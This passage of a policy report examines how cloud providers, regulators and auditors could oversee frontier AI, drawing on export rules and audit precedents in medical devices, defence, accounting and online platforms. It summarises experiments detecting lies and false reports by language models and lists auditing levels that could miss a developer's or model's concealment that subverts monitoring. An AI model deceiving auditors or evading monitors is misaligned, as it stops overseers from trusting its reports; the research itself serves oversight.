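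The same limit applies to enforcement, since a provider can easily close an account but can't block one particular model without seeing what the customer runs. Security is a different problem, because even large providers may not be good enough at it. Heim and colleagues thought that existing protections, if the customer also took proper care, would stop most opportunistic attackers but almost certainly not state-backed hacking groups.

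### The rules in December 2026

The reporting duty never took effect. In January 2024 the Department of Commerce (2024) proposed a rule based on the Biden order and on an earlier one from the last days of the first Trump administration. It would have made American cloud companies verify the identity of every foreign customer. If the customer was a company, they would also have had to identify anyone who had substantial control over it or owned at least 25% of it, as the National Law Review explains. According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, providers would also have had to report training runs when they had "knowledge" of a deal with a foreign person that resulted, or could result, in a large model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. Knowledge included awareness of a high probability, so a provider could not avoid the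 duty by choosing not to ask.

President Trump revoked the Biden order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the training reports. The identity checks are based on the earlier order, but they have apparently never become binding either. In May 2026 the AGORA database still listed the Department of Commerce text as a proposed rule.

Congress has concentrated on China. American export controls restrict sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies, but those companies can rent the chips instead. On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. According to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), the bill would let the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, regulate remote access to controlled technology and penalise violations. Freshfields' *Remote Access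 or Remote Possibility?* (2026) notes that the bill was still moving through Congress at the end of July. It will lapse if the Senate doesn't pass it before the session closes in January 2027. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that industry groups and foreign governments oppose the bill, and thinks that whether such controls are viable depends partly on how robust the enforcement technology is.

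A less demanding bill, the Cloud Security Act, appeared in June. It would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

BIS then acted without waiting for Congress. Its interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS had held in 2009 and 2014 that renting out computing was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule narrows that position. Anyone who sends advanced chips to a data centre abroad now needs a licence if they know it will provide a "significant" amount of computing to companies that are based, or have an ultimate parent based, in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. If a data centre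 starts serving such customers later, its owner or operator may need the licence. Data centres and chip exporters must investigate who owns and controls their customers. Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. Running at 40% of peak speed, those 760 chips would need about a year to perform the 10^25 operations at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and more than ten years to reach California's threshold of 10^26. The rule therefore covers much smaller customers than the laws on frontier models do.

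The rule requires a data centre to find out who owns its customer, but not what the customer's model can do or whether anyone has tested it. If an American developer rents enough chips in the United States to train a frontier model, no federal rule appears to require the provider to tell anyone.

Data centres that were already serving the restricted customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS decides applications case by case. If most operators apply near the deadline, the first backlog under the rule may be at the licensing office.

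### How much work would watching involve?

The labour depends mainly on how many customers a rule covers. Suppose a large provider has ten customers that rent enough chips to train a frontier model. If checking each one's ownership and declared training runs takes 20 working days a year, one full-time employee could do it. If the rule instead covers 100,000 foreign customers of every size, and each check takes half an hour, the provider needs about 31 people. Amazon, Microsoft or Google could afford either, so a shortage of staff is a weak argument against requiring such companies to keep records.

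False alarms are a better argument that the duty is too much for providers. Suppose customers run 2,000 large jobs a year on one provider's chips, and ten are training runs they should have declared but didn't. A detection program that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 2% of the other jobs would raise about 49 alarms, 40 of them false. Investigating 49 alarms is not much work for the provider. But if it pauses a 10,000-chip job for a day to ask questions, the customer loses $480,000 worth of computing at $2 per chip per hour. A provider that does this often will lose customers to one that doesn't, so it has a reason to set the threshold for an alarm too high.

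In its *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), the industry group i2Coalition asked the Commerce Department to let providers avoid this work by relying on customers' own certifications about their AI models. The request is understandable because a provider can't see the model, but a certificate alone adds little, since the customer is the party the government wants to check. Heim and colleagues suggest a better use for such statements. If a customer says it trained several small models rather than one large one, the provider can compare that with its records of how the chips ran and report only the cases that don't fit.

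Customers also have confidential information to protect. Records of a training run show roughly how large a developer's next model will be and when the run ended. Providers already hold much of this information, but a duty to analyse and report it would expose it to more people. Heim and colleagues point out that data protection law mostly protects individuals and gives companies fewer rights, so a narrow rule for a few corporate customers is easier to write. They also warn that oversight by American providers could make foreign governments reluctant to buy from them, and that AI work could move to countries with laxer rules.

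### When the provider has a stake in the customer

Cloud companies often have a share in their customers' businesses, whereas a bank that reports a suspicious transfer usually has no such stake. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used more than 13,000 public documents to map the links among about 9,700 organisations. They note that one company may rent out computing, train its own models and sell applications, and that investments between companies can create conflicts of interest. Some of these investments form a circle, with each company investing in the next. The map probably misses some of these ties because public documents leave out private deals.

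Microsoft has been OpenAI's partner, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic while selling it computing power. If one of these providers reported an undeclared training run by its partner, it could reduce the value of its own investment and lose one of its largest customers. Google also has a reason to monitor Anthropic too closely, because it sells models that compete with Claude and could learn from how Anthropic uses its chips. Separate compliance staff who are barred from talking to the investment or model teams would reduce both risks, but an outsider would have to check that the separation works.

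A company that trains on its own chips, as Google and Meta both do on a large scale, has no outside provider to watch it. Heim and colleagues therefore wanted the duties to cover internal use, so that a company could not escape them by saying it had no customer. But the company would then be reporting on itself. For an independent check, a regulator would need its own inspectors or third-party auditors to examine the records. This would return to auditors some of the work that duties on cloud providers were supposed to spare them, although checking usage records requires skills that are less scarce than those needed to test a model for biological risk.

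Concentration makes supervision easier, since a regulator can cover most rented frontier computing by dealing with a handful of companies. But with so few providers, mistakes also do more harm. A developer that loses access by error can't easily find 25,000 free chips elsewhere, and every company whose product runs on that developer's models may be affected. Cen and colleagues describe this kind of chokepoint as a way for a local failure to spread through the system.

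### Smaller providers

A compliance office with a fixed cost takes a much larger share of revenue at a small data centre than at a large one. Suppose the staff and software cost $500,000 a year. A provider with 1,000 chips, each rented all year at $2 an hour, earns about $17.5 million and spends nearly 3% of it on compliance. A provider with 100,000 chips rented on the same terms spends 0.03%.

A provider with 1,000 chips could still fall under the November rule, because a single Chinese-owned customer renting most of them would exceed the threshold. Its staff might have to trace that customer through subsidiaries in several countries without an in-house export lawyer. Operators of several sites have another problem because, as Morrison Foerster explains, the rule adds up computing across "linked" data centres, meaning those networked to work as a unified whole. The firm suggests that operators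 consider separating the chips that serve restricted customers from the rest.

Small providers probably have the basic records, since Heim and colleagues drew their list of what providers collect partly from the privacy policies of a sample of large and small companies. But a small provider may not be free to act on those records. If one customer supplies half its income, cutting that customer off could bankrupt it. Exempting small providers would solve this, but it would also show customers who want to evade the rules which providers to use. Exempting small jobs makes more sense, since most small providers would then have no customers to report.

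### How much computing does an audit need?

An auditor pays for computing when it queries a model and again when it analyses the answers. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI paid for the analysis with about $400,000 of credits, which is convenient but leaves the developer in control of the budget. The experiments by Goyal and colleagues, in which small neural networks carried out three audit tasks, also tested whether more computing could make up for a developer's refusal to open its model.

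Goyal and colleagues call each of these networks a probe. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the audited model's answer. The next level added the model's confidence, and further levels added its hidden layers, the intermediate stages of its calculation, starting with those nearest the output. The researchers ran each combination of access, queries and probe size 64 times.

The first task was to estimate the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people, using 4 to 100 queries. It used 1,650 small models trained with different amounts of bias. In the second task, which used another 1,500 trained models, the probe had to spot false reports from an imaginary developer. The developer sometimes reported the model's answer to a different input, chosen to flip the result while looking plausible. In the third task, the probe had to detect lies by four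 published language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, instructed either to answer truthfully or to deceive.

The table shows how much each resource helped. For false reports and lies, the score is the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen dishonest answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

| Task | More queries | Larger probe | More access |
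| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Measure the gap between two groups | Error falls by 0.04 to 0.10, if the probe is fairly large | Error falls by 0.02 to 0.10 | Error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 |
| Spot false reports | Helps up to about 100 queries per model, if the probe sees more than the answer | Rarely helps, except for the smallest probes | Score rises from 0.50 by about 0.19 in all |
| Detect lies | Score rises by 0.17 without hidden layers, by 0.06 with them | Score rises by 0.035 at most | First hidden layer adds 0.13, each later one 0.01 or less |

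In the fairness task, more queries and a larger probe can substitute for access because the gap between the groups appears in the model's answers, and the auditor mostly needs enough answers to measure it. For false reports, a probe that saw only the answers stayed at 0.50 regardless of its size or the number of queries.

Lie detection fell in between. The average score was 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. With one hidden layer, 100 transcripts were enough for 0.92, and 3,000 gave 0.98. A developer could therefore save the auditor many queries by opening one layer, and opening the rest would add little. But the score from text alone was 0.91 for Google's Gemma and 0.78 for Mistral's model, where more transcripts could make up for the missing layers. A regulator that set the required access after studying Gemma might set it too low for Mistral.

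The probes did much worse on kinds of lie that were absent from their training data. With the most data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind, in which a model under pressure picks a different answer from the one it would normally give, the probes for two of the models did no better than guessing. Training on more transcripts usually made these scores slightly worse, perhaps because the probe had learned the peculiarities of one kind of lie. An auditor looking for an unfamiliar form of deception therefore can't count on more access or more data to find it.

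In this study, "compute" means the number of parameters in the probe. The largest probe had 200,000, which an ordinary laptop can handle. The study found that more compute barely helped detect lies, but this does not show that an auditor of a frontier model can manage with few chips. Much of the computing in a real audit goes into running the audited model, and the study counts those runs as data. Going from 100 transcripts to 3,000 takes thirty times as many runs. The charts also show the best of the 64 attempts as judged on the test questions, which somewhat overstates how well the probes perform. The method is the main thing that carries over to real audits. Before demanding access or a computing budget, an auditor or regulator can work out which of them the question needs.

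### Can auditors use public computing?

Several governments pay for computing that researchers can apply to use. The US National Science Foundation began a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in January 2024, the EU shares supercomputers through EuroHPC, and Britain has its own programme. These schemes could help auditors of models whose parameters are public. A 70-billion-parameter model takes up about 140 gigabytes at the usual precision, so it fits on two chips with 80 gigabytes each, and a public supercomputer has thousands of chips.

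Free chips are much less useful for auditing a closed model. The developer won't copy its parameters to a public machine, so the auditor has to query the model on computers the developer owns or rents, which requires credits and a higher usage cap. A public scheme could pay for the credits, so the auditor wouldn't depend on a gift from the company it was examining, but only the developer could raise the cap.

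Auditors may not qualify in any case. The American pilot was open to researchers at universities, non-profits and public agencies, and to small companies with federal grants. METR might meet those terms, but a commercial audit firm probably would not. Applications could also take too long. A study of lie detection can wait six weeks for an application to be assessed, but an audit of a model that launches in four weeks cannot. The pilot also relied partly on contributions from private partners, including Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic, so an auditor that used it to stay independent could still end up using computing donated by a company it was auditing.

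## What happened when outside checks became compulsory in other fields?

Most compulsory AI checks have not started, so workload estimates still depend on assumed numbers of clients and audits. But there are records of what auditors and their clients did once the law required checks in medical devices, defence contracting, company accounts and online platforms.

### Medical devices in the EU

The EU replaced its medical device laws in 2017, after the manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse had sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone instead of the medical silicone its notified body had approved. The new rules required more clinical evidence and made every notified body reapply for designation. Stricter supervision had already reduced the number of notified bodies. MedTech Europe's *Notified Bodies (NBs)* (2018), an infographic from the industry's trade association, reports 87 in 2012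 and 59 in July 2018, none of which had yet qualified under the new law. About 314,000 of the 500,000 devices on sale needed new certificates by May 2020.

MedTech Europe expected each designation to take 18 months on average. The European Commission's *Targeted evaluation* (2025) of the device rules found an average of 1,041 days (about 34 months), although the most recent successful applicants took 745 days. The two slowest steps were checking on site that the applicant had corrected its faults (a median of 245 days) and waiting for the national authority's decision after a joint team of experts gave its opinion (197 days).

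The table combines Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026), which gives the number of designated bodies, with survey data from the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026). Applications and certificates are running totals.

| Date | Designated bodies (nearest year-end) | Applications so far | Certificates so far | Certificates per 100 applications |
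| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2021 | 18 | 1,840 | 224 | 12 |
| October 2022 | 36 | 8,120 | 1,990 | 25 |
| October 2023 | 42 | 17,846 | 5,599 | 31 |
| October 2024 | 50 | 28,037 | 10,497 | 37 |
| October 2025 | 52 | 33,107 | 17,507 | 53 |

The gap between the two totals overstates the backlog. By February 2026 the applications included 9,724 requests to change an existing certificate, as well as applications that notified bodies had refused or manufacturers had withdrawn. Still, about half of the notified bodies took 13 to 18 months to go from a signed contract to a new certificate covering both the product and the manufacturer's quality system, and another four in ten took longer.

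Manufacturers caused much of the delay. According to the Commission's evaluation, certification time was split almost evenly between them and the notified bodies. In February 2026, only 14 of 52 notified bodies said that more than half of the files they received were complete. Incomplete files made up 25% of the reasons that notified bodies gave for refusing applications, and lack of staff made up about 6%.

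Legislators responded by extending the deadlines. The EU's stricter rules for medical devices began to apply in May 2021, a year late because of the pandemic. Devices certified under the old law originally had until May 2024 at the latest to comply, but high-risk devices now have until December 2027 and medium-risk ones until December 2028, subject to conditions. The Commission said the extensions were meant to prevent shortages and give notified bodies and manufacturers time to catch up, according to RAPS's *EU Commission proposes major reforms to MDR*. Some devices can therefore stay on sale under old certificates for more than eleven years after the EU adopted the stricter rules.

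Capacity did recover, and by late 2025 the Commission judged it comparable to the level under the old law. By then, manufacturers and other interested parties no longer saw capacity as a main problem for medical devices. Only six of the 51 bodies designated by October 2025 were new, so most of the growth came from existing bodies regaining their status.

Work then began to decline, and Team-NB's members cut their own assessment staff by 8% in 2025 and their outside contractors by 21%. Eglovitch (2026), in *Team NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates*, quotes the association as saying that some bodies might have to close. Team-NB expected applications to keep falling until legislators voted on the next reform. It warned that bodies could not rehire quickly because training one person takes 12 to 18 months.

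The evaluation concluded that the 2017 rules had caused unnecessary costs, bottlenecks and delays for patients (Amand-Eeckhout, *Medical devices*, 2026). The Commission responded to these problems in December 2025 by proposing to replace five-year certificates with periodic reviews based on risk (Morgan Lewis, *European Commission Issues Proposal to Simplify Medical Devices Regulations*, 2025). The text was still open to change in September 2026 (Trevino, *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*). A manufacturer that expects easier rules has a good reason to wait before applying.

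Some manufacturers avoided the new checks by dropping products. Eglovitch cites a study by the consultancy EY, which found that more than half of the EU's device companies had reduced their ranges to cope with the rules. The Commission's evaluation says that devices for small groups of patients were affected most, since they earn too little to justify the cost of certification. It is harder to tell whether the checks became weaker. The evaluation reports no major safety crisis since the change, but most devices on the market still had old certificates, so there is little evidence yet of how well the new assessments work.

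This is the closest precedent for high-risk AI in Europe, because many of the same organisations will do the work. Team-NB expects AI designation to begin in early 2027. If it took 745 days, the first bodies would qualify in early 2029, months after the rules for AI in products start to apply. The AI procedure may be faster because existing bodies can reuse their documents, but they will still have to correct faults and wait for a national authority. Only existing device bodies have temporary powers to cover the gap.

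Gaps in specialist coverage could last longer. The Commission found that few device bodies could assess some highly complex products, such as active implants. A body that wants to add a type of device has to repeat the whole designation process, and only three of nine such requests had been completed. The AI Act's separate codes for products and technologies could leave similar gaps.

### Cybersecurity certification for US defence contractors

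The Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) checks how well contractors protect sensitive but unclassified information. If a contractor holds information critical to national security, a private assessment organisation must carry out a Level 2 assessment against 110 requirements before the Pentagon awards the contract (DoD Office of Inspector General, 2025). The requirement began to appear in contracts in November 2025, and a second phase is scheduled for 10 November 2026.

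An early count by CyberSheath, which sells compliance services, found 83 assessment organisations and 118,000 companies that would need CMMC Level 2. ExecutiveGov later reported 103 organisations and about 100,000 companies, while Pacific CMMC Intelligence put the number of companies at 76,000. Summit 7's *There Are Enough CMMC Assessors, Contractors Just Aren't Ready* (2026) reports that 1,717 companies had certificates in July 2026, including 279 added in the previous month, the largest monthly rise of the rollout. Even on the lowest estimate of demand, that is about 2% of the companies, and certifying the rest at 279 a month would take about 22 years.

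People in the business disagree about whether assessors are the bottleneck. Coalfire Federal's *The CMMC Capacity Crunch Has Quietly Started. Are You Ready?* (2026) says there are too few assessors and warns of delays lasting months or years. Summit 7 calculates that assessors could have issued more than 2,900 certificates by July. They issued 1,717, which would be about 59% of that capacity. Summit 7 and Secureframe both blame contractors who aren't ready.

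Long waits and spare capacity can exist at the same time. The UCF Business Incubation Program's *CMMC Readiness Gap Delays Certification for 50 Percent of Defense Contractors* describes assessors turning contractors away before the assessment starts because the contractors' documents are inadequate. Those contractors often wait six to twelve months for another appointment. If the assessor can't fill the cancelled slot at short notice, the assessment team sits idle even though it is fully booked for the next six months.

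Most of these sources sell assessments or help companies prepare for them, so they have an interest in making contractors hurry. Summit 7's argument still seems plausible for 2026, because a list of waiting customers doesn't show how many of them could pass. It may not hold for long, though. KLC Consulting's *CMMC Assessment Bottleneck* gives a phase-in schedule that peaks at about 16,000 certifications a year, or more than 1,300 a month. Summit 7 estimates that assessors could have done about 70% more work than they did, but the peak would require nearly five times the June figure.

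The growing number of assessors also raised doubts about their quality. The inspector general examined whether the Pentagon had properly vetted assessment organisations against 12 requirements. *DoD Audit Flags Weaknesses in Cybersecurity Certification Vetting*, by the law firm Wiley, warns that a contractor who relies on an inadequately authorised assessor could face claims of false certification. Weak vetting doesn't prove that any assessment was poor, but it can leave a contractor who has paid for a certificate exposed to this legal risk.

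Supply grew by about a quarter between the two counts, and the Pentagon phased in the duty over several years. Most contractors remained uncertified. They can't hold the protected information under contracts that require a certificate, and ExecutiveGov reports concern that the Pentagon will lose access to small, innovative firms.

CMMC is more relevant to ordinary high-risk AI systems than to frontier models. An EU manufacturer with a poorly prepared technical file could waste an assessor's time just as an unready contractor does, and a quick preliminary check of the file might free more capacity than hiring another assessor. The comparison is weaker on training, because new CMMC assessors have 110 listed requirements to learn and no equivalent list exists for judging whether a frontier model would deceive its developer.

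### The busy season in financial auditing

Listed companies must publish audited accounts every year, and many end their financial year in December. Their auditors therefore have to do much of the work in the same few months. The deadline hardly moves and the client can't skip the audit, so if auditors have too much work, the quality of their audits will probably suffer.

*The Effect of Workload Compression on Audit Quality* (López and Peters, 2012) tested this with 8,384 annual observations of companies from 2006 to 2009. Companies audited in the busy season had larger abnormal accruals, which are gaps between reported profit and cash flow that a company's business doesn't readily explain. They were also more likely to meet or narrowly beat certain profit targets. Both can be signs that managers have adjusted the figures and the auditor has let them. The pattern was stronger when more of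 an auditor's clients shared the same year-end.

December companies may differ from others in ways that have nothing to do with their auditors. *The effect of changing fiscal year-ends on audit fees and audit quality* partly avoids this problem by studying companies that moved their year-end into or out of the auditor's busy period. Companies that moved to a quieter period paid lower fees and their audits took less effort, but audit quality did not change. This conflicts with the earlier result but doesn't settle the question, because companies that change their year-end may be unusual too.

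Heavy workloads may reduce audit quality for some clients more than others. *Workload Leverage and the Effect on Audit Quality* compared audit offices from 2004 to 2015. Outside the Big Four accounting firms, heavier busy-season workloads were associated with lower audit quality for "accelerated filers", generally larger listed companies that must report sooner. At the Big Four, they were associated with lower quality for companies that were not accelerated filers, possibly because big firms under pressure protect their most prominent clients. An overloaded AI evaluator might likewise assign its best people to the developer whose models attract the most attention.

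Senior staff can be the limiting resource even in a large firm. A summary from the European Accounting Association reports that audit quality fell when a partner's work was concentrated in a short period. It recommends that senior partners limit their hours because they review others' work badly when overloaded. Hiring more junior auditors would not help a partner who already has too many files to review.

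*Auditor Perceptions of Audit Workloads, Audit Quality, and Job Satisfaction* surveyed more than 700 auditors. They reported working five hours a week beyond the point at which they believed quality began to fall, and often 20 hours beyond it at the peak. The survey recorded opinions about quality and did not count errors, but auditors know which checks they rushed.

A better indicator of failure is a restatement, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published. George Mason University (2024) describes research that linked advertisements for accounting jobs to later misstatements, presumably because the openings distracted auditors or drew them away. The link was stronger in offices with heavy busy-season workloads and for jobs at private companies, where reporting rules are looser and accountants' work is easier. AI evaluators face similar competition from developers, who can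 hire the people who examine their models.

Together, the studies make it likely that heavy workloads lower audit quality in at least some offices. But the studies measure associations, and abnormal accruals can't be converted into a number of missed errors, so the results don't support a rule such as "10% more work means 5% worse audits". The auditors' working conditions resemble those of an AI evaluator facing a fixed launch date. However, a financial auditor's mistake may be discovered when the company corrects its accounts, and researchers can count those corrections. An AI evaluator who runs out of time and misses a dangerous capability may leave no comparable trace.

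### Annual audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year. The European Commission's rules for these audits gave auditors a special role in assessing compliance early on. The first reports appeared at the end of 2024.

Three established accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, according to the DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). In the second year 23 services published reports, and Gjorgjiev (2026) names only two others, Temu and XNXX, that had not done so by early December. There was no visible queue and nobody had to postpone the duty, probably because firms that large could move staff from other work.

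The auditors did criticise the companies paying them. Gjorgjiev reports that every audit in 2024 except Wikipedia's contained negative conclusions, and that 19 platforms received negative opinions in 2025. But each report covers many obligations, so a negative conclusion on one is little evidence of how thoroughly the auditor examined the rest.

For *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, Holznagel (2025) read most of the first reports and found many of them "not very ambitious". Some left gaps that Holznagel considers illegitimate. Auditors seemed reluctant to interpret the law or seriously assess systemic risks, especially those from recommender systems, the algorithms that choose what users see. Some reports also disclosed compliance benchmarks that the platforms had defined themselves. The Commission had hoped for early judgments on a new law, but an auditor who interprets an untested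 duty risks an argument with the client and possibly with the regulator.

Solarova and Pecher (2026) examined selected audit reports on three duties that involve algorithms: limits on profiling minors, transparency about recommender systems, and restrictions on advertisements that use sensitive data. They point out that little is known about how effectively such audits check compliance. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares reports on all 23 services, but KPMG is an interested party because it is one of the auditors.

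Each platform chooses its own auditor, and X changed auditors after the first round. A company can have ordinary reasons to switch, such as price or a conflict of interest. But an auditor who knows a client can leave has less reason to press that client on a point the law doesn't settle.

These audits are probably the best guide to what will happen under the White House Accord. In both cases, a small number of rich companies must hire an outside auditor by a fixed date, and the auditors have few agreed tests to apply. Every company will probably find an auditor in time, but some of the audits will probably be shallow.

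### Hiring algorithms in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 covers automated tools that help employers choose whom to hire or promote. Employers that use them must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish it and tell candidates about the tool, or face civil penalties, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The state comptroller, New York's public auditor, reviewed how the city enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025.

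City officials found one possible violation among 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found 17 among the same companies, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Those companies may not be typical, but the difference shows how much the result depended on who did the review. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the city's reviews.

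According to a summary of the comptroller's findings reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), officials struggled most when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. From outside, such an employer looks the same as one that uses no AI. Job applicants often don't know that software has screened them, so they have no reason to complain.

Nothing in the comptroller's findings suggests a shortage of auditors. Employers who ignored the law created no work for auditors, and they had little reason to start complying when the city noticed only one problem among 32 companies. If enforcement improves, demand for audits could rise quickly without any change in the law. The comptroller made 13 recommendations, and the city has promised to adopt most of them.

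The same thing could happen with many ordinary uses of AI, where thousands of companies decide for themselves whether a rule covers their software. Frontier developers are well known, so they can't hide as easily. But they can use a powerful model internally for months before the public learns that it exists, and auditors can't ask to test it if they haven't been told about it.

### What carries over to AI

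The small number of frontier clients makes a shortage of auditors easier to fix. CMMC may need tens of thousands of assessments, while six companies signed the White House Accord, so a few extra teams could noticeably reduce the load. But a new firm that trains people to examine frontier models has only a handful of possible customers, and losing one could wipe out a large part of its income. Disagreeing with a client is therefore riskier for it than for an accounting firm that audits thousands of companies.

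AI also changes too quickly for extended deadlines, the remedy Europe used for medical devices. A hip implant that waits 18 months for a new certificate is usually still the same implant, with a record of how earlier patients fared. A frontier developer may release several models in that time. If legislators extend a deadline for AI, newer and more capable systems will reach the market before it arrives, and evidence about older ones may be of little use in judging their risks. Team-NB's staff cuts also show that assessors who expect the rules to change again may shrink during a delay instead of preparing.

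Extra auditors are less likely to improve checks when standards are unsettled. Financial auditors can rely on long-established accounting rules when a client objects, and CMMC assessors have 110 requirements. The Digital Services Act auditors had less to rely on, and platforms filled some of the gap with their own benchmarks. AI developers could do the same. If a developer defines "adequate" monitoring as whatever its current system does, a second or third auditor will probably reach the same favourable conclusion as the first. A regulator could prevent that by publishing a few minimum tests before the audits begin, even if it has to revise them every few months.

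## Which work can developers, governments and auditors divide among themselves?

With published minimum tests, auditors would know what to look for, but somebody would still have to run the tests. Developers, public bodies or customers could take over some of the auditors' work. This would help only if they have time for it and the auditors don't have to redo most of it.

### The developer tests and an outsider checks

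Developers already test their own models, so outsiders could check that work instead of starting afresh. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes three ways an assessor can do this: rerun some of the developer's tests, review whether the tests measure what the developer says they measure, or examine the whole argument from the results to a decision about release. The Forum is the developers' association, so it has a reason to favor a method that leaves them in charge of the testing.

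Rerunning a test can expose a coding error, a biased scoring method or a result that changes when someone rewords the prompt. To rerun it, the assessor needs nearly the same version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules. Even then, a different result doesn't prove that the developer made a mistake, because a model's answers vary from run to run. An assessor who only reviews the methods might notice that a test for biological weapons risk covers only general microbiology, but can't catch a fault in how the developer ran it.

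Rerunning a random sample of a developer's test results can reveal general carelessness but will probably miss a single false result. Suppose a developer reports 200 results, ten of them wrong, and an auditor reruns 20 chosen at random. The auditor has about a 66% chance of picking at least one wrong result. If only one result is wrong, the chance is 10%, even if the release depends on that result. According to the Frontier Model Forum, assessors therefore tend to rerun results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. Adding some random ones would also help, because a developer can guess which results will attract attention.

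In this example, the auditor avoids nine-tenths of the testing, but the developer has to do more work to keep records that let an outsider repeat its tests. The public also loses some of the benefit of independent testing, because a sample of reported results can't include a test that the developer never ran. Checking also requires access to more than a model's reported answers. In experiments by Goyal and colleagues, probes that used only those answers could not detect false reports at all.

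### Public bodies take the most sensitive tests

Some tests produce information that could help an attacker, such as a reliable way to get weapons advice from a model. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine audit regimes to work out which AI audits governments should do themselves. Eight were American and covered civil aircraft, medical software, credit ratings, company accounts, radio devices, and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. The ninth was the EU's regime for large online platforms.

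Researchers scored each industry on seven factors, often using rough measures, such as salaries to estimate how rare the skills were and Google News results to estimate public concern. Public bodies generally did more of the auditing in industries where a few companies dominated and the audits were "critical". An audit is critical if the possible harm is large or uncertain, the claims are expensive to verify, or the information is sensitive.

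Stein and colleagues assign an AI audit by first asking how critical it is. A critical audit should go to a public body or to an auditor that a public body appoints. They then ask who has the staff, skills and access for the audit, or could build them up efficiently. If there are many audits and they don't need sensitive information, private firms may be the better choice. On this basis, public bodies would take part directly in tests that concern national security and need access to a model's internals. Private firms under public supervision could audit a developer's governance and most of its security, and run standard benchmarks through an external interface.

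*Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024), the longer version of the study, estimates how many public employees this might take. It scales the audit staff of American regulators to the 2024 revenue of the US generative AI industry, about $25 billion.

| US audit regime | Public audit staff | Staff if scaled to a $25 billion industry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
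| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Power-grid cybersecurity | Fewer than 30 | 250–400 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Credit ratings, radio devices and company accounts | 30 or fewer each | Fewer than 30 each |

Stein and colleagues conclude that a public body in a jurisdiction the size of the United States would need hundreds of audit staff if AI proves highly critical and a few companies continue to dominate it. They call these estimates rough, and the scaled figures in the table depend heavily on market size. Nuclear cybersecurity ranks first with only 40 actual employees because its market is so small. If AI revenue doubled, every scaled figure would double, even if the same companies released the same number of models. The study didn't measure how well any of the nine regimes works, and its advice assumes that the way an industry divides its audits broadly suits that industry.

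Private evaluators would have less to do under this division, but governments would have to hire from the same small group of people. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) compares base pay for technical staff. The EU's AI Office offers $52,000 to $109,000 for senior roles, the UK's AI Security Institute $126,000 to $175,000, and METR $200,000 to $340,000. The AI Office had about 125 staff in late 2025, including lawyers, economists and policy analysts. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU code wanted 100 people in the office's safety unit alone. Unless its pay rises, the AI Office could face the same shortage of staff if it takes over tests from METR.

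A government could also appoint private specialists to do critical audits. This wouldn't increase the number of specialists, but developers would no longer pick their own auditors. Under the White House Accord, the companies hire the auditors themselves.

### Deeper audits for the leading developers

Auditors can also save time by examining some developers less deeply than others. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which set out what an auditor must do to justify each degree of confidence.

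| Level | Time and access | Auditor's work | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off | Run private tests, read the documents supplied, interview key staff | Differences between documents and practice; deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 | At least several months; partial access to the model's internals, samples of training logs, records of decisions | Repeat some of the developer's tests, interview staff across the company, confirm that the audited model is the one in use | Problems outside the sample; sustained deception | $1 million or more |
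| AAL-3 | Several years; full access to every model and authority to examine anything | Monitor training runs and major decisions as they happen | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; access to hardware, facilities and training data | Send in several independent teams, inspect without notice, test chips for tampering | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

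The costs are very uncertain. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year if investment came promptly.

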